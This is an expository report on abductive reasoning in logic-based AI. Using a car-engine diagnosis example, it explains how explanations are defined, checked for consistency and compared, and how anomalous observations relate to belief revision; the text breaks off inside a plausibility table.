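# Abduction in Logic-Based Knowledge Representation: How Explanations Are Defined, Tested and Compared

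## Reasoning from an observation back to an explanation

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. A driver sees the temperature needle in the red and supposes that the engine has lost its water. A doctor hears a patient wheeze and suspects bronchitis. Neither explanation follows from the evidence, because other causes produce the same signs, but both are sensible places to start. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the name and classed abduction as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction.

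Philosophers have mostly studied abduction as part of scientific method. Artificial intelligence researchers study it in knowledge representation, the branch of the field in which people write what they know about a domain as sentences of a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. If the language is a logic, explanation can be defined exactly, and one can prove which suppositions explain an observation.

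### Deduction, induction and abduction

A room contains several bags of beans, one of which holds only white beans, and a handful of white beans lies on the table. A visitor guesses that the handful came from that bag. Peirce used this example in his article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (August 1878) to show how the three kinds of inference differ. He split a deductive argument into a rule, a case and a result, and obtained the other two kinds by changing which of these parts is the conclusion.

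| Inference | Starting points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: that bag holds only white beans. Case: the handful came out of that bag. | Result: the handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: the handful came out of that bag. Result: the handful is white. | Rule: that bag holds only white beans. |
| Abduction | Rule: that bag holds only white beans. Result: the handful is white. | Case: the handful came out of that bag. |

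In 1878 Peirce called the inference in the last row "hypothesis". By his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he was calling it abduction, which he described there as "framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts". He also admitted that while writing an earlier paper on probable inference he had been so preoccupied with induction that he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction".

Abduction is still harder to distinguish from induction than from deduction. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deduction, whereas inductive and abductive conclusions go beyond what their premises contain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven says that induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals to what would explain the observations. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of another colour may conclude that all elephants are grey because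 that would best explain why the ones they saw were grey. Douven counts this as abduction, although Peirce's scheme of 1878 would classify it as induction because the conclusion is a rule. The disagreement matters little for logic-based work, where the theory already contains the rules and the conclusion to be inferred is nearly always a case, such as what is wrong with a particular engine or patient.

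The visitor's reasoning has the form "if A then C; C; therefore A". This is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, the handful may have come from a second bag that holds both white and black beans. Peirce's later formula, as reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, has two premises: someone has observed a surprising fact C, and C would be a matter of course if A were true. It avoids the fallacy by concluding only that there is reason to suspect A. But if B would also make C a matter of course, the formula gives reason to suspect B too, and it provides no way to choose between them.

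A suspected explanation is worth having when it can be tested. Peirce divided the work among three kinds of inference: abduction supplies the hypothesis, deduction draws testable consequences from it, and induction evaluates it in light of the test results. Douven gives the discovery of Neptune as a historical example. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, assuming there were no further planets in the solar system. The theory might have been false, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an eighth planet instead, and observers soon found it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a similar cycle carried out by Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes. Adam stored its background biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish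 between the hypotheses, and then revised their probabilities.

### The engine example

A small example from car repair will serve for most of what follows. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob used it in 1995 in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction*, a study of how hard it is to compute explanations. An engine burns a mixture of fuel and air, which is rich if it has too much fuel and lean if it has too little. The background knowledge consists of five sentences:

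- The mixture is not both rich and lean: `¬rich ∨ ¬lean`
- A rich mixture causes high fuel consumption: `rich → high_fuel`
- A lean mixture causes overheating: `lean → overheating`
- Low oil causes overheating: `low_oil → overheating`
- Low water causes overheating: `low_water → overheating`

The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" (allowing both), and the arrow means "if … then". A mechanic who observes both high fuel consumption and overheating may suppose any of four things: a rich mixture, a lean mixture, low oil, or low water.

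These sentences illustrate all the logical vocabulary the subject needs. An atom is a simple statement with no logical words in it, such as `rich`. A literal is an atom or the negation of one, so `rich` and `¬lean` are both literals. A clause joins literals with "or", as the first sentence does. The other four can also be written as clauses. For example, `rich → high_fuel` is equivalent to `¬rich ∨ high_fuel`, since each is false only when the mixture is rich and consumption is not high. A Horn clause is a clause with at most one positive literal, meaning an atom without a "not" in front of it. All five sentences are Horn clauses. The clause `low_oil ∨ low_water` is not, because it has two positive literals. Someone who knows only this clause knows that the oil or the water is low, but not which. Horn clauses can express plain rules and plain prohibitions, which cover a good deal of practical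 knowledge.

A theory is a set of sentences taken as known, here the five above. Logicians determine what follows from a theory by considering every possible situation, meaning every way of making each atom true or false. Six atoms give 64 situations. A theory T entails a sentence M, written T ⊨ M, if M is true in every situation in which all of T is true. The engine theory with `low_oil` added entails `overheating`, because the engine overheats in any situation where oil is low and the fourth sentence holds. A set of sentences is consistent if at least one situation makes all of them true. The engine theory is consistent, because all five sentences hold when all six atoms are false, meaning that there are no faults and no symptoms. Since neither symptom is present in that situation, the theory alone entails neither, and an observed symptom still needs an explanation.

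Entailment is also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If low oil entails overheating, then low oil and low water together still entail it. This is because an added premise can only rule out situations in which the original premises are true, and a conclusion that is true in all of those situations is true in all that remain.

Abduction is not monotonic, as Douven points out, and the engine example shows why. Suppose the mechanic has noticed only the overheating, which a lean mixture would explain. The mechanic then learns from the fuel bill that consumption is high. In this theory, only a rich mixture explains high consumption, and a mixture cannot be both rich and lean. The mechanic must therefore give up the lean-mixture explanation, even though every step of entailment was monotonic.

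With both symptoms on the table, the search for explanations is short. An explanation here is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails everything observed. (The exact definition comes in the next section.) High fuel consumption has one rule leading to it, so every explanation must include `rich`. Overheating has three, but `rich` excludes `lean`, and that leaves oil, water, or both:

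- `{rich, low_oil}`
- `{rich, low_water}`
- `{rich, low_oil, low_water}`

Four hypotheses make sixteen possible sets, counting the empty one, and the other thirteen fail. Eight of them leave out `rich`, so they do not account for the fuel. The set `{rich}` alone does not account for the heat. The remaining four fail because they contain both `rich` and `lean`.

Among those four, `{rich, lean}` is inconsistent with the theory, because no situation makes both atoms true along with the theory's first sentence. It has some surface appeal, since the rich mixture would produce the high consumption and the lean mixture would produce the heat, each by a good rule. But premises that cannot all be true together entail every sentence, because no situation makes them all true and the conclusion false. Rich plus lean therefore "explains" the overheating, but it would explain a cold engine equally well.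 Poole and Mackworth's *Propositions and Inference*, a textbook chapter, excludes contradictory assumptions from explanations for this reason.

All three remaining sets pass the same test, so comparing them requires further criteria, which later sections cover. Size determines whether the third set is worse than the others because it includes more assumptions than necessary, and likelihood determines whether low oil is a better guess than low water.

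### Choosing hypotheses and inventing them

The mechanic chose from an existing list of four faults. Philosophers call this selective abduction. Creative abduction introduces a hypothesis that was not already listed, perhaps with a new concept, as when J. J. Thomson concluded from the way cathode rays bend that they consist of negatively charged particles.

Recent work on language models draws a distinction similar to the one between selective and creative abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates selecting the best of several hypotheses from generating one, while *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) treats the two as successive stages of a single process. However, generating a hypothesis is not always creative. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, generation ranges from recalling a familiar pattern to synthesising a new theory, and only the far end of that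 range is creative. The engine problem also has a generating stage, but forming its sixteen sets is trivial.

Peirce wanted abduction to be creative. He held that it is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise of Peirce's formula ("if A were true, C would be a matter of course"). Anyone using the formula must therefore have thought of A already. So the formula can describe at most how someone adopts a hypothesis as worth pursuing, not how they came up with it.

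The objection to Peirce is a fair description of abduction in logic, where the list of hypotheses and the rules connecting them to the symptoms are given as part of the problem. If the real fault is a stuck thermostat, which is not among the four listed faults, the method will return the same three answers as before. Adding "stuck thermostat" to the list would not help unless somebody also wrote a rule connecting it to overheating. The creative part of the job falls to the person who writes the theory. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warns that one may end up believing "the best of a bad lot", and in logic-based abduction the lot is listed explicitly.

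Nobody seems to have a good formal account of creative abduction. In *Abductive Computational Systems*, Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) reviewed theories of abduction and programs that perform it, and concluded that neither deals adequately with generating creative hypotheses. They searched fifteen years of conference papers on computational creativity and found only six systems that used abduction or prompted it in their users. The sample is small, and they concede that it misses programs whose makers never use the word "abduction". Still, they seem right that abductive logic programming, which extends ordinary logic programs with statements that the program may assume, works well for diagnosis and in closed, well-defined domains but struggles outside them. Almost all the theorems in the rest of this report concern selective abduction.

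### How the subject entered artificial intelligence

Abduction entered the field through work on diagnosis and a search for a simpler way to reason from assumptions. In 1984 David Poole, Randy Goebel and Romas Aleliunas, then at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wanted something simpler than the existing formal accounts of reasoning in which conclusions can be withdrawn. They proposed to leave the logic unchanged and have the user supply the facts and the forms of the hypotheses that the program might assume. Poole recalls on a University of British Columbia page that he claimed one night in the graduate bar that an interpreter for such a language would be easy to write in Prolog, a logic programming language, and that it existed by the following morning. The system, called Theorist, was soon used for diagnosis, including working out what misunderstanding would produce a student's wrong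 answers.

Using it, the group noticed that they were doing two different things with one mechanism. Lecture slides by Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.7*, distinguish the two. In abduction, the statement to explain is given, and one looks for assumptions that would account for it. In default reasoning, nobody yet knows whether the statement is true, and the assumptions serve as an argument for it. Usually one first uses abduction to explain what one has seen, then default reasoning to predict what else to expect. By March 1990, enough people were working on abduction to hold a three-day symposium at Stanford University, and O'Rorke (1990) collected its papers in *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction*. The standard survey of abductive logic programming followed in 1992. Aliseda's *Seeking Explanations* (1997) described a "bewildering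 variety" of explanatory reasoning and proposed to sort it by the kind of inference involved, the kind of observation that triggers it and the kind of explanation it produces.

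## The three parts of an abductive problem

An abductive problem has three parts: what one already knows, what one wants to explain, and what one may suppose to explain it. In the engine example, these are the five sentences about the car, the two symptoms, and the four possible faults. Researchers have stated the problem in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they specify about what one may suppose.

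### Four forms of the problem

The shortest form of an abductive problem is a pair ⟨T, M⟩ of a theory and an observation that the theory does not entail. Molick and Belle (2026), in *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing*, begin with this form and count as a solution any formula φ that, together with the theory, entails the observation. In symbols, T ⊭ M but T ∪ {φ} ⊨ M, where ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ∪ combines two sets of sentences. They also say that solutions should be consistent, but treat this as a separate property.

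The pair places no limit on φ, so the observation can serve as its own explanation: the engine is overheating because it is overheating. Molick and Belle therefore adopt a condition from Aliseda's work, that φ must not entail M by itself. This condition is easy to get around. The sentence "the oil is low or the engine is overheating" does not entail overheating by itself, since it is also true when the oil is low and the engine is cool. Together with the rule `low_oil → overheating`, it does entail overheating, because the engine overheats in either case. The sentence meets every condition but gives the mechanic no information beyond the original observation.

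Eiter and Gottlob shut out such answers by making the hypotheses part of the problem. Their form has four components, ⟨V, H, M, T⟩. V is a finite set of atoms, H and M are subsets of V, and T is a consistent set of sentences that use only atoms in V. An explanation is a subset S of H such that T ∪ S is consistent and T ∪ S ⊨ M, which means that T ∪ S entails every atom in M. The engine problem in this form is:

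- V = {`rich`, `lean`, `low_oil`, `low_water`, `high_fuel`, `overheating`}
- H = {`rich`, `lean`, `low_oil`, `low_water`}
- M = {`high_fuel`, `overheating`}
- T = the five sentences of the previous section

Since `overheating` belongs to V but not to H, it cannot explain itself. "The oil is low or the engine is overheating" cannot explain it either, because it is not an atom. The search is also finite, but it grows quickly, and forty hypotheses would give about a trillion candidates. Changing any component creates a new problem. For example, if M contained only `overheating`, ten of the sixteen candidates would be explanations instead of three.

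A garage with a fleet of vans would need a separate `low_oil` atom for each van. *Explanation and Prediction* (Poole, 1989) avoids this by stating the problem for first-order logic, which has variables and can express "for every van". Theorist uses this form, so its user can supply hypotheses with variables. A ground instance of a hypothesis replaces each variable with the name of a particular thing, so `low_oil(X)` has the instances `low_oil(van_1)`, `low_oil(van_2)` and so on. A scenario is any set of ground instances that is consistent with the facts. An explanation is a scenario that, together with the facts, entails the observation.

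*Assumption-based Reasoning* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) uses a small abstract example to show the difference between a scenario and an explanation. Deriving `a` requires both `b` and `c`. Either `e` or `h` gives `b`. Either `g` or `f` gives `c`, and `h` and `m` together give `f`. Also, `g` gives `d`, and `d` and `e` cannot both hold. The user may assume `e`, `g`, `h`, `m` and `n`. Then `{h, m}` explains `a`, because `h` gives `b`, and `h` and `m` together give `f`, which gives `c`. The set `{e, m, n}` is a scenario, because nothing rules it out, but it does not explain `a`, because it gives `b` without `c`. The set `{e, g, m}` is not a scenario, because `g` gives `d`, which cannot hold with `e`.

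Requiring hypotheses to be ground instances can produce many explanations that differ only in the thing they name. Suppose that people who go hunting fetch a gun and go to some place, and that somebody has just fetched a gun. Every named place then gives a separate explanation, such as hunting in this forest or hunting in that one. Each new exception, such as a rule against hunting in city parks, eliminates some of them. Poole thought that "hunting somewhere" was the better explanation, and extended the definition so that a hypothesis could refer to an unnamed thing.

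Theorist also has two lists of hypotheses. Defaults are assumptions made unless there is evidence against them, such as that a broken leg is sore. Conjectures are assumptions made only when there is something to explain, such as that a person has a broken leg. Poole reads defaults as "typically" and conjectures as "possibly". When the user reports a bent leg, Theorist explains it by assuming that the leg is broken (a conjecture) and that broken legs tend to bend (a default), and then predicts that the leg is sore. Without the report, it would not assume that anyone had a broken leg. All four engine faults are conjectures, since a mechanic would not assume low oil in a car that runs well.

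Abductive logic programming uses a triple ⟨T, A, IC⟩. *Approaches to Abductive Reasoning* (Merziger, 1992) describes the version that Kave Eshghi and Robert Kowalski proposed in 1988. T is a set of if-then rules. A is a set of abducible predicates. A predicate is the part of an atom in front of the brackets, such as `low_oil` in `low_oil(van_1)`, and declaring it abducible makes all its ground instances available as hypotheses. IC is a set of integrity constraints, which are general statements that must hold whatever one assumes. In the engine problem, the four rules would stay in T, and the sentence that the mixture is not both rich and lean would move to IC. This separates the sentences that lead to explanations from the one that only eliminates them.

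An explanation must satisfy the constraints, but Kakas notes in the encyclopedia entry *Abduction* that "satisfy" can be understood in several ways. The constraint may have to be consistent with the theory and the explanation, or it may have to follow from them. These readings differ greatly under ordinary entailment. The four rules together with `{rich, low_oil}` are consistent with the constraint but do not entail it, because the mixture could also be lean. Logic programs, however, usually treat whatever they cannot derive as false. Under that convention the mixture is not lean, so the constraint follows and both readings give the same result for the engine.

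### An observation that does not already follow

The pair form stipulates that T does not entail M, because otherwise every consistent candidate would count as an explanation. Suppose the mechanic adds `overheating` to the theory and then asks what explains the overheating. The theory now entails `overheating` by itself, and because entailment is monotonic, adding a candidate cannot change that. Both the empty set and `{rich}`, which has nothing to do with heat, therefore pass the test. If the mechanic then asks for minimal explanations, from which no element can be removed, only the empty set is left, whereas the original theory would have given a lean mixture, low oil and low water.

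Eiter and Gottlob's formulation needs no special clause for an observation that the theory already entails, because the empty set then counts as an explanation, which means no hypotheses need to be added. A theory can entail an observation without explaining it, contrary to Merziger's remark that an observation the theory entails is already explained. For example, a theory that includes `overheating` as a fact entails the overheating but gives no reason for it.

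Levesque (1989), in *A Knowledge-Level Account of Abduction*, defines explanation in terms of what an agent believes (a later section gives the definition), which makes the difficulty hard to avoid. People normally believe what they have observed. If T holds everything a person believes, then T already entails the observation M and nothing remains to explain, even though this is when people look for explanations. One has to ask instead what the person knew before the observation and what would have led from that to M. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Explanation and Diagnosis*, take this approach by starting from a statement that one does not yet believe and asking what would be enough to make one believe it.

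Poole handles this by storing general knowledge about the domain as facts and everything about the particular case separately, as observations. This works well when somebody writes the theory in advance, like a manual for all cars. It is harder when the theory is one agent's stock of beliefs, because other beliefs may still imply an observation after it is removed. Suppose the mechanic believes that the needle is in the red and that a needle in the red means an overheating engine. Removing `overheating` then has no effect, because those two beliefs still imply it. The mechanic must also set aside the needle reading, or treat the reading as the thing to explain.

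Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, address the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A hypothetical explanation is for something the agent does not believe, and gives a further belief that would lead the agent to believe it. A factual explanation is for something the agent already believes, and must itself be among the agent's beliefs. Someone who believes that the grass is wet, that the sprinkler was on and that it did not rain may cite the sprinkler as a factual explanation but not the rain, even though rain would also have wetted the grass. On this account, an agent usually accepts an observation only after finding an explanation, then accepts both together, and a factual explanation is a record of that step.

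They admit that this is a "somewhat nontraditional" use of the word "observation", and it does put a strain on the ordinary one: the mechanic has no doubt about the needle while wondering about the oil. As a way of organising the problem, though, it comes to much the same as Poole's separate store. Both keep M out of T until an explanation has arrived. (Observations that contradict the theory raise a further problem, which the next section takes up.)

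### Why the propositions cannot pick the explanation

Levesque argued in 1989 that a program cannot work out the hypotheses from the theory and the observation if it uses only the propositions involved. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, as opposed to the words or symbols in it. In this setting, a proposition can be treated as the set of situations in which the sentence is true, so equivalent sentences express the same proposition.

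A short reconstruction uses two atoms, p for low oil and q for overheating, and the theory `p → q`. Anyone asked to explain q would answer p, the "if" part of the rule. The theory can also be written as `(p ∨ q) → q`, which is equivalent because both sentences are false only when p is true and q is false. But the "if" part is now `p ∨ q`, so reading off the answer in the same way gives "p or q". Since the input is the same proposition both times, a function would have to return the same output. Yet p and "p or q" are different propositions, because only the second holds when q is true and p is false.

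A natural reply is that nobody would write the longer sentence, so the function should simply return p. But that is an appeal to how people write sentences, and the function does not have access to sentences. Nor do the situations themselves favour p, as a further way of writing the rule makes plain:

| The theory, written three equivalent ways | Explanation of q it suggests | Situations the theory allows in which that explanation holds |
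|---|---|---|
| If p, then q | p | p and q both true |
| If p or q, then q | p or q | p and q both true; q true and p false |
| If exactly one of p and q, then q | exactly one of p and q | q true and p false |

The explanation in the last row, "exactly one of p and q", is the most troubling. It is consistent with the theory and together they entail q, so it passes the same tests as p. But given the theory, it means that the engine is overheating and the oil is not low, which contradicts the explanation in the top row. Someone whose language had a single word for "exactly one of p and q" would find it the obvious answer. We can prefer "the oil is low" only if we already consider it more basic than the alternatives, and nothing in a set of situations shows that it is.

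An example from Brachman and Levesque shows the same thing. Their theory contains `p → q` and `¬r`, and they reject "p or r" as an explanation of q because it is weaker than it need be. But the theory rules out r, so "p or r" and p are true in exactly the same situations among those the theory allows. "p or r" is a poor explanation because the sentence contains an unnecessary letter, r, and not because of the situations it describes.

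The problem therefore has to include more than the propositions. The most direct approach is to list the hypotheses, as Eiter and Gottlob do with H and Poole does with defaults and conjectures. A slightly looser approach is to restrict the vocabulary. Brachman and Levesque require the atoms in an explanation to come from a chosen set, such as diseases or original causes, but let the explanation combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Kurt Konolige, whose definition Merziger reproduces, divides the language into causes and effects and looks for explanations among the causes. Work on ontologies (formal vocabularies of the concepts in a domain) also relies on such limits.

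Another approach is to compare the form of the sentences. Levesque called one explanation simpler than another if the literals that occur in it are a proper subset of the other's. By this measure, p is simpler than "p or q", but it is not simpler than the observation q, because neither {p} nor {q} is a subset of the other. The observation therefore remains as an explanation of itself. This also happens in an example from Brachman and Levesque's slides, where the method for explaining `g` from three rules returns two informative answers and `g`. They also need the restricted vocabulary to exclude `g`.

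A procedure by Philip Cox and Tomasz Pietrzykowski needs no list of possible causes. It assumes the observation is false, works backwards through the clauses until none applies, and then negates the result. If the engine is not overheating, then by the rules the mixture is not lean, the oil is not low and the water is not low. None of these leads further back, so the procedure returns a lean mixture, low oil and low water as possible causes. Whoever writes the theory therefore determines the possible causes by choosing where to stop writing rules. If `leak → low_water` is added, the procedure returns the leak instead of low water.

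Boutilier and Becher add a ranking of situations by plausibility, but this does not fully replace a choice of hypotheses. They take a statement to be as plausible as the most plausible situation in which it is true. If the mechanic thinks that overheating with low oil is more plausible than overheating without it, p ranks above "exactly one of p and q". But p cannot rank above "p or q", because every situation that makes p true also makes "p or q" true.

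### Turning any statement into an atom

A list of atoms may look too narrow for serious use. A mechanic might want to suppose that the oil or the water is low without saying which, or that some rule holds which the theory does not contain. A simple device provides for both. Choose a new atom that occurs nowhere in the problem, add a sentence to T defining it as equivalent to the formula in question, and put the new atom in H. For the undecided mechanic the definition would be:

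`low_fluid ↔ (low_oil ∨ low_water)`

The double arrow means that the two sides are true in the same situations. With `low_fluid` in H, the set `{rich, low_fluid}` becomes an explanation of both symptoms. The rich mixture accounts for the fuel consumption, and overheating follows by a rule whichever fluid is low.

Adding the definition doesn't change which statements in the old vocabulary follow from the theory, because each situation for the old atoms fixes the value of `low_fluid`, so the new sentence excludes none of them. The same device works for observations. As Brachman and Levesque point out, one can explain a complicated formula β by adding a new letter p with `p ↔ β` and explaining p, since a hypothesis leads to p in the enlarged theory exactly when it leads to β in the original one. Eiter and Gottlob therefore lose no generality by admitting only atoms into H and M.

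Theorist has a version of this for hypotheses. The user names a formula, and the system adds the fact that the name implies the formula, then uses the name as the hypothesis. One-way implication is enough because assuming the name lets the system derive the formula, and the name is consistent with the theory whenever the formula is. A whole rule can therefore be a hypothesis. Poole's treatment of wet grass contains a named rule that rain makes grass wet and another that wet grass is cold and shiny. When the user observes cold, shiny grass, one explanation consists of last night's rain plus the names of those two rules. Because the explanation includes the rules as well as the event, a user who knows that a tarpaulin covered the lawn can reject the rule that rain makes grass wet and still accept that it rained.

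Logic programs, which conclude "not g" after failing to prove g, need a similar trick for negative hypotheses. Eshghi and Kowalski replaced each "not g" with a new abducible atom g* and added the constraint that g and g* never hold together. If birds fly unless they are abnormal, the program can then explain why Sam the songbird flies by assuming `ab*(sam)`, which means that Sam is not abnormal, provided nothing shows that Sam is abnormal.

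The encoding's definition of `low_fluid` contains the clause `¬low_fluid ∨ low_oil ∨ low_water`, which is not a Horn clause, and theories with non-Horn clauses are generally harder to reason with.

The device also doesn't avoid Levesque's argument. It can put any formula on the list, but it doesn't help decide which ones belong there. Two atoms allow sixteen different propositions, and the six atoms of the engine problem allow 2⁶⁴, about eighteen billion billion. Naming all of them and putting every name in H would add names for `overheating` and for "the oil is low or the engine is overheating", and would bring back all the empty answers.

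### How much of the answer the list assumes

Once someone has listed the hypotheses and written rules from them to the symptoms, it can seem that only selection remains. In an example from Molick and Belle, a patient has a cough and a fever. The background knowledge says that flu causes both symptoms, pneumonia causes both along with chest pain, and a cold causes only the cough. They conclude that flu is the best explanation. Pneumonia also entails both observed symptoms, but it is not considered because their set of possible explanations contains only flu.

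According to Kakas, such lists assume that everything the theory leaves undetermined lies in the abducible predicates, and that the rules completely define the observable predicates in terms of the abducibles and other background knowledge. This is a strong assumption. In car diagnosis, the theory must already cover every fault a car can have and what each one leads to, so that only the faults of the particular car are unknown. The stuck thermostat in the previous section violates this assumption.

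Still, some approaches require the user to supply more than a list of hypotheses. In what Merziger calls the set-cover approach, the user also supplies a function that assigns to each set of hypotheses the observations it accounts for. The objection is nearly right there, since all that remains is to pick sets that cover the observations. Levesque complained that a small change in the underlying knowledge can force the user to rewrite much of the function. In the logical forms of abduction, the theory determines this function. A mechanic who learns that low oil also raises fuel consumption adds one rule, `low_oil → high_fuel`, and `{low_oil}` then explains both symptoms without the mechanic having to specify that it does.

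A short list of hypotheses can have consequences that are not apparent from the list alone, as a circuit example shows. Brachman and Levesque describe a five-gate adder that receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1. It should produce a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it produces a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. The hypotheses are only that each gate is working or broken. The theory describes the wiring, the normal behaviour of every gate and how some gates behave when broken. Of the 32 combinations of working and broken gates, eight entail the faulty output, and these reduce to three explanations. In one, a particular exclusive-or gate is broken and both and-gates are working, while the other two gates may be in either state.

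The list also determines how deep an explanation should go, which logic cannot settle. Brachman and Levesque observe that sore joints in general may or may not be a suitable explanation for a patient's sore elbow, and that untreated arthritis explains the sore joints. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about the arthritis. For a mechanic who tops up fluids, "low water" is deep enough, but one who repairs radiators needs `leak` on the list. Choosing H is in this sense part of asking the question, and two people with the same theory can reasonably choose different lists.

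So the objection is weak against using these definitions in diagnosis, where people often know the possible faults and need to find the actual ones. The practical danger is that the list may omit the true cause, and a wrong answer from it looks the same as a correct one. People can see the omission only when nothing on the list explains the observations. If a test shows that the mixture is not rich and fuel consumption is still high, the engine problem has no explanation, and somebody has to extend the theory or the list.

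## Consistency with the background theory

An explanation must be consistent with the theory and, together with it, entail the observation. Adding hypotheses to a candidate explanation never destroys the entailment, but it can make the candidate inconsistent with the theory.

### Why entailment is not enough

An inconsistent candidate such as `{rich, lean}` entails every sentence, so it would explain any observation. Suppose the car also has a flat tyre. None of the five sentences mentions a flat tyre and no fault on the list leads to one, so the problem should have no explanation. Without the consistency requirement, the problem would have four explanations, `{rich, lean}` and the three larger sets that contain it.

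Requiring explanations to be small would not rule out `{rich, lean}`. For the two original symptoms, it is the same size as `{rich, low_oil}`, and removing either member leaves a symptom unexplained.

Programs that search for explanations need a separate test for consistency. Atocha Aliseda's method uses semantic tableaux, which are trees that a program builds while looking for situations in which the theory is true and the observation false. A branch without a contradiction, called an open branch, describes such situations. A hypothesis closes a branch if it contradicts something on it. If it closes every open branch, no such situation is left, and the theory with the hypothesis entails the observation. But a hypothesis that contradicts the theory also closes every open branch. As Aliseda (2007) points out in *Abductive Reasoning*, this search would therefore also produce every explanation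 that is inconsistent with the theory. To exclude these, the program adds each candidate to a tableau for the theory alone and rejects it if all the branches close.

### Hypotheses that fail only together

A rich mixture is consistent with the engine theory, and so is a lean one, but the two together are not, so checking each hypothesis separately is not enough. Checking every pair is not enough either. Suppose a receipt shows that yesterday a garage corrected a rich mixture, topped up the oil or topped up the water, but not which. The theory then gains the sentence `¬rich ∨ ¬low_oil ∨ ¬low_water`. Any two of the faults can still occur together, but not all three, so `{rich, low_oil, low_water}` is no longer an explanation, while `{rich, low_oil}` and `{rich, low_water}` remain explanations.

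Aliseda's own algorithm built some explanations by joining partial ones, and Joke Meheus and Dagmar Provijn observed that the results could be inconsistent. Aliseda accepted the criticism and tightened her definition of a partial explanation.

Once a set fails, every larger set that contains it fails too. With forty hypotheses, a single forbidden pair eliminates a quarter of the trillion or so candidates. The same fact gives the explanations a regular shape. Take two explanations, one contained in the other, and any set of hypotheses in between. The set in between entails the observation, because it contains the smaller explanation, and it is consistent, because the larger one contains it. It is therefore an explanation as well. (This regularity breaks down when the data are inconsistent, as described below.)

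How many candidates the criterion excludes depends on what the theory states. In the engine example, only the first sentence, that the mixture is not both rich and lean, can make a candidate fail. Without it, all sixteen candidates would be consistent, because the four remaining rules are satisfied when all six atoms are true. Every candidate is likewise consistent with a definite Horn theory, which consists only of facts and if-then rules with a single positive conclusion. For example, if a medical theory lists what each disease causes but never states what a disease excludes, every combination of diseases is consistent with it.

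### New knowledge can remove an explanation

The mechanic checks the dipstick and finds plenty of oil. This adds `¬low_oil` to the theory and rules out two of the three explanations, leaving only `{rich, low_water}`. In the earlier fuel bill example, the mechanic had to give up an explanation because there was more to explain. Here the observation is unchanged, and the two explanations are lost because the theory has grown.

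Only the consistency requirement causes the loss. Because entailment is monotonic, the enlarged theory with `{rich, low_oil}` still entails both symptoms, but it is now inconsistent and so entails everything else too. With both requirements, new knowledge can add or remove explanations, whereas with entailment alone it could only add them. If the mechanic had instead learned that low oil also raises fuel consumption, the number of explanations would have risen from three to seven.

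If the water is also full, no explanation is left because every hypothesis on the list has been ruled out, although the symptoms are still consistent with what the mechanic knows. A problem can also lack an explanation because the theory rules out the observation itself, in which case adding hypotheses to the list will not produce one.

### Observations that contradict the theory

Let ¬M stand for the denial of the observation, so that it is true when at least one observed fact is false. If T entails ¬M, then M has no consistent explanation, whatever the hypotheses are:

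1. T ∪ S entails ¬M for every S, because adding premises never removes a conclusion.
2. If T ∪ S also entails M, no situation makes T ∪ S true, so S is inconsistent with T.

Boutilier and Becher object that the ordinary definition allows no explanation for an observation that contradicts the background theory, yet people look hardest for an explanation when something happens that they thought would not. For example, a technician who believes that a machine is working properly, and deduces from this what it should do, can find no consistent explanation of a fault.

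Aliseda calls an observation novel if the theory entails neither it nor its denial, and anomalous if the theory entails its denial. The abstract of *Seeking Explanations* lists novelty and anomaly as the two triggers of abduction. The observed orbit of Uranus was anomalous because Newton's theory, together with the assumption that there were no further planets, entailed a different orbit.

One can often avoid anomalies by leaving out of the theory any belief that may have to be given up. The engine theory does not include the belief that the engine is in good order, so overheating is a novelty and the ordinary definition applies. In the adder circuit of the previous section, "this gate is working" is likewise a hypothesis rather than part of the theory. This works well for diagnosis, where we know in advance that components break. However, it covers only the beliefs that whoever wrote the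 theory expected to give up, and an observation may contradict others.

If the background theory entails the negation of the observation, no explanation can be consistent with the theory, so the theory has to change. Soler-Toscano and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Abduction for (non-omniscient) agents*, call this an anomalous problem and define its solution in two steps. The agent first revises the theory so that it no longer entails the negation, which turns the anomaly into a novelty, and then looks for an explanation in the usual way. They add that an agent who has not yet worked out that their beliefs exclude the observation will treat an anomaly as a novelty, and will notice the conflict only after further reasoning.

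This definition requires only that a suitable revision exists, but there are usually several. For example, the astronomers could have given up Newton's theory, but Adams and Leverrier gave up the assumption about planets instead. A full account must specify which belief to give up.

### Abduction as belief revision

Boutilier and Becher take their answer from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory ranks an agent's beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how unwilling the agent is to give them up. When new information contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent gives up the least entrenched ones and then adds the new information.

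An equivalent method, and an easier one to follow on an example, ranks whole situations by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. To revise by a sentence A, the agent finds the most plausible situations in which A is true, and then believes whatever is true in all of those. Boutilier and Becher illustrate this with a lawn. The ranking below fits their example, with every situation not shown ranked lower still:

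| Plausibility | Rain | Sprinkler | Lawn | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | no | off | uncovered | dry |
| Second | yes | off | uncovered | wet |
| Second | no | on | uncovered | wet |
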